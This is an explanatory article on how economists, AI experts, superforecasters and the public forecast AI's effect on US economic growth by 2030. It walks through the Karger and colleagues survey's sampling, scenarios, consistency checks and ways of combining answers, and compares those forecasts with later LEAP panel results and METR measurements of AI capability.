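# Will AI bring rapid economic growth by 2030? How economists and forecasters disagree

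## What does it mean to forecast rapid growth from AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise economic growth by taking over or speeding up work that people now do, and by helping researchers find new ideas sooner. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree widely about how large the effect on the United States will be by 2030 and in the decades after. Some expect an effect too small to notice in the official statistics, while others expect the economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, provides the main evidence on what these groups believe. It reports a survey of economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

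"Rapid growth" means that economic output grows well above 4% a year, the best rate the United States has sustained since the Second World War. It differs from "rapid AI progress", which refers only to the technology. AI could progress rapidly while the economy grew at its usual pace. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, for example, AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, but the scenario leaves open whether firms use those systems and what happens to output.

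### GDP and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so it rises when the country produces more, but not when only prices rise. News reports usually give GDP as a percentage, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis explains is the change in real GDP since the previous quarter or year. GDP doesn't measure everything people gain from a technology. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that GDP largely excludes the use of AI for unpaid work at home.

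Growth over several years needs a single number, and the usual choice is the annualised rate: the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total change. For the five years from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030 it is

annualised growth = (real GDP in 2030 ÷ real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1.

Karger and colleagues used a two-year example to explain annualised growth to their respondents. Growth of 2.5% in one year and 2.9% in the next compounds to 5.47%, which is equivalent to 2.70% a year. An annualised rate smooths out sudden changes. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year for four years and then by 10% in the fifth, the annualised five-year rate would be only about 4%.

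News reports also annualise growth, but from much shorter periods. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?* explains that the headline rate for a quarter is what growth would be if that quarter's pace continued for a year. A 1% rise in three months is therefore reported as 4.1%. Quarters like that are fairly common, and they don't count as rapid growth in the sense used here because rapid growth has to last.

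Many AI forecasts concern productivity rather than GDP. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. *Productivity*, an overview from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also counts energy and materials among the inputs in its definition. If a bakery buys a second oven and the same bakers make more bread per hour, labour productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the extra oven can account for the extra bread. If the bakers reorganise their morning and make more bread per hour with the ovens they already had, both rise.

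The size of a growth forecast depends on what it measures. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a study by three economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, who expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. They expected a larger gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked), of 0.4 to 0.9 points, because firms that become more efficient also invest more. GDP growth is roughly growth in labour productivity plus growth in total hours worked, so if AI led many people to stop working, GDP would grow more slowly than labour productivity.

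As a recent baseline, real GDP grew by an average of 2.39% a year over 2020–2024, the latest five-year figure that Karger and colleagues showed to respondents. In businesses outside farming, labour productivity grew by 1.94% a year and TFP by 0.97%. Growth varies a good deal from year to year. The official series, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, shows growth of 1.3% in 2022, 3.4% in 2023, 2.4% in 2024 and 2.0% in 2025. Karger and colleagues use the postwar boom of 1951–1973, when growth averaged 4.06%, as the historical high point. The population was growing faster then, so the same rate today would mean a larger yearly gain per person.

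### What a growth rate does in fifteen years

The difference between 2.5% and 4.7% looks small, so the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. A growth rate g multiplies the economy by (1 + g)^15 over that time. The table below applies this formula to a US GDP of about $32 trillion, the figure for this year in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

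| Growth per year | Economy after 15 years | Time to double | US GDP after 15 years, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.4 times today's | 28 years | $46 trillion |
| 4.7% | 2 times today's | 15 years | $64 trillion |
| 10% | 4.2 times today's | 7.3 years | $134 trillion |
| 30% | 51 times today's | 2.6 years | $1,640 trillion |

These figures are for the whole economy, and income per person rises more slowly if the population grows. Growth of 4.7% a year would still double total income in 15 years, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) calls growth of 4–5% already massive. It adds that growth would not jump overnight from its present rate. If growth stays near that rate for the first few of the 15 years, it has to be faster than 4.7% in the later ones for income to double on time.

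Two thresholds recur in the debate. Double-digit growth means 10% a year or more. Explosive growth means roughly 30% a year or more, which is more than ten times the recent US rate. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses this second threshold.

Much smaller effects than these would still be worth a great deal of money. Conversable Economist calculates that if AI added 1.3 percentage points to annual growth, the top of one OECD range, the US economy would be $416 billion larger after one year than it would otherwise have been, and more than $4 trillion larger after ten. A forecaster can therefore think AI will be very valuable and still put the chance of 10% growth close to zero.

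### The range of published views

Cunningham collected 14 estimates that appeared between March 2023 and September 2025. They include those by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu; Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model; Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD; Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs; Anton Korinek and his co-author Suh; and Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. The table also includes three figures from 2026, one of them from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whom Moll and Imas cite.

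| Who | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | +0.07 points a year (TFP) |
| Arnon | September 2025 | +0.15 points a year (GDP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues | June 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3 points a year (labour productivity) |
| Briggs and Kodnani | March 2023 | +1.5 points a year (labour productivity) |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4–5% a year in total |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 10–15% a year in total |
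| Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" scenario | September 2026 | 15% a year in total by 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18% a year in total |
| Erdil and colleagues | March 2025 | 30% a year in total (world) |

The first four rows of the table give AI's contribution to growth, while the rest give the total growth rate, so the gap between the middle rows is smaller than it looks. If the Goldman Sachs figure of 1.5 percentage points were added to recent US growth, the total would be close to 4%, not far from Moll and Imas's figure. The top and bottom rows remain far apart even after this kind of adjustment.

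Some of these numbers are not forecasts. Korinek and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Anthropic, modeled three scenarios but call none of them a prediction and attach no probabilities to them. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Erdil's group built a model that produces 30% growth with some reasonable settings, but Cunningham quotes him as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Moll and Imas offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline than 10% but decline to call it a forecast. The low figures also depend on assumptions. Acemoglu's comes from a calculation in which AI affects only 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

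### Two questions in one number

Every figure in the table depends on a judgement about how capable AI will become and another about how the economy will use AI of that capability. Karger and colleagues start their paper by describing growth predictions as joint forecasts of AI's capabilities and its diffusion, meaning its spread into use.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute most of the gap between high and low growth estimates to different expectations about AI capabilities. AI researchers tend to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, and most economists do not. But people who expect rapid progress in AI don't always expect rapid economic growth. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has begun and will continue, but consider growth above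 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years because they expect the effects to reach GDP slowly.

The Anthropic model treats how capable AI becomes and how quickly people adopt it as separate inputs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the model's "substantial" scenario, in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge-work tasks without it, and the economy grows at about twice its normal rate. The "extreme" scenario, with 15% growth, requires both far more capable AI and quick adoption.

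Probability theory gives an exact way to combine the two. List a set of scenarios for AI progress such that exactly one of them will come true. Then, for any growth threshold x,

P(growth > x) = Σ P(scenario) × P(growth > x | scenario).

The vertical bar means "given that", and Σ means adding up the products for all the scenarios. P(scenario) is the answer to the question about AI, and P(growth > x | scenario) is the answer to the question about the economy. A model run such as Anthropic's covers only the economic part, because it calculates what growth would follow from a certain kind of AI but not how likely that AI is.

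These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they express how strongly a person believes something. They can't be calculated by counting past cases, because no economy has yet had machines that outperform people at most tasks. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten balls. A single outcome cannot show that such a number was wrong, but a long record can, because events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen about one time in ten.

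A forecaster can express her uncertainty about growth in percentiles. She thinks growth has a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below her 50th percentile, or median, and a 10% chance of exceeding her 90th percentile. She therefore sees an 80% chance that growth will fall between her 10th and 90th percentiles.

Take an imaginary forecaster, Ruth, who gives the rapid scenario a probability of 20%. If that scenario comes true, she expects growth of 4% a year, with a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th of 10%. These are conditional forecasts, because they assume a particular scenario. If AI progresses more slowly, her median is 2% and she rules out double-digit growth altogether. Her unconditional forecast takes both possibilities into account, each weighted by its probability. It gives growth above 10% a chance of

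0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.02, or 2%.

Ruth's unconditional median forecast is only a little above 2% growth, because she gives slower progress an 80% chance. (Unlike an overall probability, an overall median is generally not the weighted average of the figures for each scenario.) Anyone who saw only that median might conclude that she thinks AI hardly matters, although she expects growth to double if AI progresses rapidly.

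Now suppose Omar gives rapid AI progress a 50% probability, but sees only a 4% chance of growth above 10% if it happens and no chance if it doesn't. His overall probability is also 2%, since 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02. Ruth and Omar would seem to agree if they were asked only about the chance of double-digit growth. To show that they disagree about both AI and the economy, a survey has to ask them for the probability of each scenario and their growth forecasts within it.

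## How did the main survey collect its forecasts?

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the probability of each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and to forecast growth both under each scenario and unconditionally. Respondents submitted their answers between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. They took eight hours on average, because the survey also covered employment, inequality and six possible government policies, and required written explanations of their forecasts.

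*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts that the survey's results will be the best estimates available for some time, although the blogger had not yet read all of the paper's more than 200 pages. How reliable the numbers are depends on who answered, what they imagined when they read the scenarios, and how the authors combined several hundred answers into a few headline figures.

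### Who answered

| Group | Where the authors found them | Final sample | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Research on AI or economic growth, conferences, top-100 economics institutions, lists of prominent economists | 69 | $100 an hour |
| AI industry professionals | Research and engineering staff at leading AI companies and well-funded start-ups | 27 | $100 an hour |
| AI policy professionals | US think tanks | 25 | $100 an hour |
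| Superforecasters | Past forecasting tournaments | 38 | $60 an hour |
| General public | An online survey panel | 401 | $30 or $40 in total |

Karger and colleagues paid experts and superforecasters for five to ten hours of work and offered prizes of up to $500 for the best written explanations. In most of their results, they combine the industry and policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts".

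Economists qualified if they had a PhD in economics or a related field, worked as an economist for an organisation in an OECD country, and had either 300 citations or a post at a top-100 institution. After the survey closed, the researchers checked whether the economists met these criteria, using a web-searching AI agent and information gathered by human assistants. The number of economists fell from 90 to 69.

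Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, a response rate of 3%, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 29% among the public. Experts willing to spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI may well see the subject differently from those who ignored the invitation. It's hard to guess in which direction, because enthusiasts might be keener to answer, but so might sceptics frustrated by the enthusiasm.

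The economists who answered were also more junior than those who didn't. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, against 57% of everyone invited, and 10% had at least 10,000 citations, against 26%. They were also more European, with 35% working in North America, against 55% of those invited. The researchers had hoped for 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and got two. In their summary, they nevertheless describe the sample as 69 "leading economists". That is generous, since 63% had never published in any of the five most prestigious economics journals, though most had at least 1,000 citations.

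To correct part of the imbalance, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of economists who were underrepresented in the sample. Economists with more than 20 years of experience, for example, needed to count about twice as much as their numbers would imply. They adjusted the weights for experience and for continent (North America, Europe or elsewhere) in turn, repeating this until the weighted sample matched the invited economists on both. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest.

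Appendix G of the paper compares the results with and without these weights. The economists' median unconditional forecast is 2.5% growth a year either way. In the rapid scenario, reweighting lowers the median for 2025–2029 from 3.5% to 3.3%, and for 2045–2049 from 4.0% to 3.5%. Senior and North American economists therefore seem to expect somewhat less growth from highly capable AI than their junior and European colleagues. The drop for 2045–2049 is noticeable but small compared with the range of growth rates that a typical respondent considered possible.

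Reweighting can correct only for the characteristics used in the weights. The sample of 69 economists was too small to weight by age, citations or publications as well, and the authors had no measure of how interested the non-respondents were in AI. They did not reweight the other groups, so the results for AI experts describe the 52 people who answered, not the AI industry or the policy world as a whole.

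In February 2026 the authors gave a shorter version of the survey to a second sample, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where many of the authors work. It had recruited its members separately, and its economists had a median of 2,200 citations when the panel began. The 54 economists who answered gave a median growth forecast of 3.0% for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario, close to the 3.3% in the main survey. This makes it less likely that the growth forecasts come from an unusual set of volunteers. But LEAP members had also volunteered, to answer monthly questions about AI for three years, so the two samples could share a bias.

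### The three scenarios

Each scenario is several paragraphs long and describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. The table below condenses the texts in Appendix H.2.1.

| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Runs labs with human assistants and quickly improves solar cells or parts of fusion reactors, without revolutionary inventions | Finishes years of research in months, weeks or days, and produces breakthroughs such as tailor-made cancer cures |
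| Coding and office work | Does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; resolves most customer complaints | Does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days; can replace nearly all customer service staff | Matches or beats every freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal and administrative worker |
| Creative work | Writes decent short stories; makes a song as good as a major label's | Writes novels that publishers could release after normal editing; makes songs as good as the best of 2025 | Writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; makes an album worthy of the top Grammy |
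| Agency (acting independently) | Handles clear tasks of up to an hour like a competent assistant; plans and books a family holiday | Manages projects lasting several days, including suppliers and budgets | Negotiates book and film contracts; runs a publishing house or film studio like a very good chief executive |
| Robotics | Makes coffee and loads the dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help; cars are not yet fully self-driving | Does the same chores in any US home as fast as most people; robotaxis go wherever human drivers can | Does the chores and fixes the plumbing in any home in the world, better than most people; does the full range of skilled factory work |

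Karger and colleagues also specified that a capability counts only if the computing power for a task costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in the same time in 2025, and if the AI is usually at least as reliable as the people who do that work for a living. The rapid scenario therefore excludes AI that is capable but too expensive to use, such as an AI programmer that writes excellent software for ten times an engineer's salary. The cost limit applies only to computing, however, so a respondent could still assume that robots are expensive to build.

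Respondents also read in the instructions that laws, social norms or the slow work of fitting AI into a business could keep firms from using a system that can do the job.

Respondents imagined a panel of experts in AI, economics and policy who, at the end of 2030, must each pick the scenario that best matches the world. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, not the probability that every detail of it would come true. Because progress might be faster in some domains than in others, respondents had to consider which scenario would match best overall. The economists' average probability of 14% for the rapid scenario therefore includes some doubt about how future experts would judge uneven progress.

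The mix of software and robotics also complicates the growth forecasts. If AI outperforms every programmer and lawyer by 2030 but robots still get lost in unfamiliar kitchens, one respondent might call that rapid progress and another moderate. When both forecast growth "in the rapid scenario", they may have different kinds of AI in mind, so an apparent disagreement about economics would partly be about technology.

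The paper acknowledges that respondents may have imagined different things, but considers the effect small. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario texts mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This reasonably addresses the concern, but if many respondents assumed weaker robots than the rapid scenario describes, their growth forecasts are for a less capable AI than the label suggests. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent could imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI far beyond anything in the table.

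### The growth questions

The GDP question, in Appendix H.4.1, asked for the annualised percentage change in US real GDP between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030. A second part asked the same for the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. For each period a respondent gave eight numbers:

- a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the unconditional forecast;
- a 50th percentile (median) for the slow scenario;
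- a 50th percentile for the moderate scenario;
- a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues asked for the same set of percentiles for labour force participation, unemployment, median household income and the share of wealth that the richest 10% of households own. They asked only for medians for total factor productivity and labour productivity, so the survey did not measure how uncertain respondents were about those two.

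Forecasters were not asked directly for the probability that growth would exceed 5% or 10%. Readers have to work it out from the percentiles, and usually have to assume how quickly the probabilities shrink beyond the 90th percentile.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period, 2025–2029, ends a year earlier. A respondent could therefore expect AI to reach the rapid scenario's level in late 2030 and growth to rise sharply in 2031, and without contradiction forecast modest growth for the first period. The second period leaves plenty of time for AI to affect the economy, but respondents had to imagine for themselves what AI would do between 2030 and 2050.

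Respondents saw a graph of past growth next to the question. This encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The recent average on the graph was about 2.4%, and the worked example of annualised growth used similar rates. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data, and give this as one possible reason why even the AI experts forecast less growth than some prominent people in the industry. Since all the respondents had the historical data in front of them, we can't tell from their answers how large the effect was. It was probably weaker for economists than for the public, because economists already know roughly how fast the US economy grows. Past growth is also relevant evidence, so a forecaster who starts from it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

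The scenario question also gave respondents an anchor. They read that an earlier panel of 361 experts had, on average, expected 29.8% of future panellists to choose the slow scenario, 47.9% the moderate and 22.3% the rapid. The economists' average probability for the moderate scenario was almost the same, at 47.4%, but their 14% for the rapid scenario was well below the earlier panel's 22.3%, so they evidently did not just copy those figures.

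### Checking the answers

Respondents gave eight numbers for each of two periods, so they could easily mistype a number or contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on the medians and emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers failed one. These respondents could revise or keep their forecasts, and those who spent a lot of time on the review could earn another $50. Karger and colleagues did not contact the public about their answers.

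Only one of the checks could lead the authors to drop an answer. A respondent's unconditional median must lie between her lowest and highest medians for the three scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true. A respondent who forecasts 2% growth in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate and 4% in the rapid cannot consistently forecast 5% overall. If she did not correct this, the authors dropped her GDP forecasts for that period.

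The other checks flagged answers that were odd but possible. One flagged forecasts of yearly GDP growth below −2% or above 30%. Someone who forecast 40% growth would have received an email, but her answer would have stayed in the data. Another flagged respondents who thought faster AI progress would push an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of the sample expected. A third compared the unconditional forecast with the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. This check was very lenient. If the unconditional forecast was 2.5%, the two had to differ by more than 12.5 percentage points to be flagged.

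The main GDP results use only respondents whose forecasts were consistent in both periods. That left 64 of the 69 economists, 47 of the 52 AI experts and 35 of the 38 superforecasters, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The public's conditional forecasts are therefore less reliable than the experts'.

Asking people with unusual forecasts to reconsider could make a sample look more conventional than it is. Appendix F suggests that this effect was small. After the revisions and exclusions, the economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the AI experts' median fell from 4.0% to 3.7%. The economists' unconditional median did not change.

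### Combining the answers

For their main results, Karger and colleagues take the median of each percentile separately: the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, then of everyone's 50th percentiles, then of everyone's 90th. The alternative is a pooled distribution. Here they fit a probability curve to each respondent's three percentiles and average the curves, so that for any growth rate x

P(growth > x) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(growth > x),

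where Pᵢ is the probability that respondent i gives and wᵢ is her weight. The weights add up to 1.

The two methods can give very different results. In the example that follows, three imaginary respondents have equal weights, and each one's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve that the authors use for GDP growth.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
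| Ana | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Ben | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Chloe | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Median of each percentile | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Pooled distribution | 1.2% | 3.1% | 8.2% |

The middle of the forecast is nearly the same under both methods, but the chance of high growth differs. The first method gives a 10% chance of growth above 5%, while the pooled distribution gives 30%, because Chloe thinks growth above 5% is likely and makes up a third of the group. The pooled chance of growth above 10% is one third of Chloe's 10%, or about 3%.

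If Chloe raised her three figures to 10%, 20% and 30%, the first method would give the same result, but the pooled chance of growth above 10% would rise to 30%. The median of each percentile describes a typical respondent and can entirely omit a minority who expect extraordinary growth, whereas the pooled distribution includes them.

Karger and colleagues prefer the median of each percentile for their headline numbers because it evens out errors in individual answers, and they cite earlier research suggesting that it may produce more accurate forecasts. They use the pooled distribution to study disagreement and warn that it isn't necessarily the best forecast. But the pooled distribution is more informative about the chance of rapid growth, because the medians stop at the 90th percentile.

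Three technical choices affect that chance. First, the fitted curve is a normal distribution, which is symmetric, although many beliefs about AI are lopsided. Ruth, the imaginary forecaster, gave percentiles of 1%, 4% and 10% for the rapid scenario, so her highest answer is twice as far from her median as her lowest. No normal distribution fits all three answers, so the fitted curve may misstate her chance of very high growth. Second, in the pooled distribution for the rapid scenario, respondents count in proportion to the probability they gave that scenario. Someone who gave it 20% has twice the influence of someone who gave it 10%, if their survey weights are equal. Third, the authors cap growth at 10% when they measure how widely the forecasts are spread, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate. They report separately how much of the pooled probability lies above the cap.

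## How likely do forecasters think rapid AI progress is?

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, every group considered rapid AI progress the least likely of the three scenarios for 2030. The table shows each group's average and, in brackets, the range containing the middle half of its answers (the interquartile range).

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% (17–60%) | 47.4% (32–65%) | 14.0% (7–20%) |
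| AI experts | 38% (17–60%) | 46% (30–60%) | 16.1% (5–20%) |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% (30–66%) | 42.4% (30–55%) | 12.6% (5–15%) |
| General public | 40.8% (20–60%) | 41.0% (30–55%) | 18.1% (5–25%) |

In a shorter summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues add up the probabilities of the moderate and rapid scenarios. The total is 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. (The AI experts' slow and moderate averages in the table are rounded because they are derived from this total.) All four groups therefore think AI is more likely than not to get beyond the slow scenario. This is a bolder prediction than "moderate" suggests, because the moderate scenario includes AI that runs laboratories with human assistants and completes almost any freelance software job of up to five days.

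The superforecasters were the only group to give the slow scenario a clearly higher average probability than the moderate one. Their accuracy record comes mostly from geopolitical questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most.

### Disagreement within the groups

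The group averages for the rapid scenario differ by at most 5.5 percentage points, and those of the economists and AI experts differ by only two. With 69 economists and 52 AI experts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The forecasts show little sign of the divide O'Neill and colleagues describe, in which AI researchers tend to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) and most economists do not. One reason may be that the economists who chose to answer take AI more seriously than most of their profession. Another may be that almost half of the AI experts work at think tanks rather than AI companies.

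Forecasts differ much more within each group than between groups. The groups' average probabilities for the slow scenario differ by about seven points, while the middle half of economists' forecasts spans 43 points, from 17% to 60%. An economist at 17% is fairly confident that AI will at least become an effective collaborator by 2030, while one at 60% thinks it will probably remain a capable assistant.

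The answers for the rapid scenario are less spread out, partly because they are low. A superforecaster at the lower quartile gives it a 5% chance and one at the upper quartile gives it 15%, which is only ten points higher but three times as likely. If both think double-digit growth is equally likely in the rapid scenario and impossible otherwise, the second's overall probability of double-digit growth is also three times the first's.

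LEAP's surveys show similar disagreement about narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of the best AI's accuracy by 2030 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecasts were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. All the superforecasters had earned that title through accurate predictions, and all had access to the same public information about AI.

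### Why LEAP's economists gave a higher probability

In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main survey. Both medians weight each economist equally, unlike the averages above. A forecast of 20% would have been at about the upper quartile in the main survey.

The timing of the two surveys could explain part of the difference. Respondents to the main survey began answering in mid-October 2025, so some had seen up to four and a half months less AI progress than the LEAP members. Others answered in the same weeks as LEAP, so the typical gap was shorter. Timing could explain the whole difference only if economists had doubled their probabilities within a few months.

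The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how much LEAP members changed their minds between summer 2025 and April and May 2026. Both times, members rated the probable impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

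These are small changes for nine months. The question was about AI's impact by 2040, not its capability by 2030, so a forecaster could have come to expect faster progress without changing her answer much. Still, if the same people's views shifted only gradually, it is hard to see why the probability economists gave to rapid progress would have doubled over one winter.

The other explanation is that LEAP attracted different economists. The panel's three-year commitment is likely to appeal to people who already think AI is important. By February 2026, the panelists also had more than half a year of practice forecasting AI, which could have made their answers more careful or simply made faster progress easier to imagine.

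LEAP members also seem to have taken rapid progress fairly seriously in 2025, before the winter in question. According to a correction discussed in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), an online post announcing the panel, the average expert expected 23% of members to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched the world best.

That 23% is a forecast of the share of the panel that will choose the rapid scenario in 2030, which is not quite the probability of rapid progress. The institute first presented it as a probability, but changed the wording after critics objected on the forum where the post appeared. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and 70% the moderate one would answer 30% for the rapid scenario. In the main survey, where respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, the same person would have answered 0%. The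 two kinds of question give the same number only in special cases, such as when a respondent expects the whole panel to agree but doesn't know which scenario it will choose.

The 23% is also an average across experts of all kinds, so it can't be compared directly with the median for LEAP's economists. With those caveats, the composition of the panel probably explains more of the gap than the timing does. Some of the gap may also be noise, since people tend to answer in multiples of five or ten. If many economists are torn between 10% and 20%, a small difference in opinion can move the median from one to the other. A range of 10% to 20% seems a safer estimate of what a typical economist who follows AI believes than the result of either survey alone.

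### Forecasts since the survey closed

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute later asked LEAP members when more than half of the panel would judge that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

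The median expert saw an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough overall probability for 2039:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%.

This is somewhat inconsistent with the main survey, in which AI experts gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 16.1% by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario is in some ways more demanding than AGI, because it also requires AI to surpass people in most physical tasks, at a computing cost no higher than a professional's pay. Forecasters should therefore expect it to be harder to reach, yet they gave it nearly the same probability by a date nine years earlier.

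Part of the explanation is that the rapid scenario only has to match the world better than the other two. AI could fall short of it in several domains and still be closer to it than to the moderate scenario, while the definition of AGI allows no exceptions among non-physical occupations. The 16.1% is also an average, which a minority of respondents with very high estimates can pull up, and the AGI figures are medians from a different set of people. But some respondents may have read the rapid scenario to mean "very fast progress" in general and paid less attention to its details. If so, the 14% and 16% overstate how likely respondents think the full scenario is.

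The Forecasting Research Institute's later LEAP surveys used the scenarios mainly to ask about consequences. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of health, incomes and life satisfaction. In both, members gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress. Neither publication gives new probabilities for the scenarios, so it is unclear how much the events of 2026 have changed forecasters' estimates of how likely they are.

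EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported in October on a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that, in every group, roughly 80% of respondents thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. This result looks much more sceptical at first, but it is difficult to interpret because the article doesn't name the groups or give the wording of the question. According to EconoTimes, the respondents judged how the world would look and did not forecast GDP.

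Someone can expect the world to look familiar in 2030 and still expect AI to become much more capable. Streets and schools may be much the same even if AI can do almost any week-long software job, particularly if firms and public services take years to change how they work. The 80% is therefore compatible with the 61% that economists gave to moderate or rapid progress, because the scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted. The two results would conflict if the question behind the 80% had been about AI's capabilities.

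### Software: how far AI has come by late 2026

The respondents gave their probabilities before March 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since. Comparing current AI with the scenarios shows which parts have already come true and which are still forecasts.

The best measurements of AI progress are for software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

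In the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. A horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, so models should succeed on well over half of comparable one-day tasks. On this evidence, AI has already passed the slow scenario's threshold for software, four years early.

The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, or about 40 working hours. At the current pace, the time horizon would exceed 40 hours around the beginning of 2027. AI might still not meet the threshold then, because the time horizon is the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, and the scenario requires it to complete almost all of them.

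The survey's reliability rule takes working professionals as the standard, and how far a 50% success rate falls short of it depends on which tasks fail. If a model always completes the same half of the tasks and fails at the rest, a client can learn to give it only those it can do. If it has an even chance on every task, the client has to check all the work, and checking a three-day program can take a long time. The time horizon alone does not distinguish between these cases.

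People also fail at long tasks, so AI's success rate should be compared with theirs rather than with perfection. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so AI may satisfy the reliability rule on those tasks even where it often fails. But freelance work may not resemble them. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, while a paying client may not fully describe what she wants, may change her mind halfway through, or may care about how easily someone else can maintain the code.

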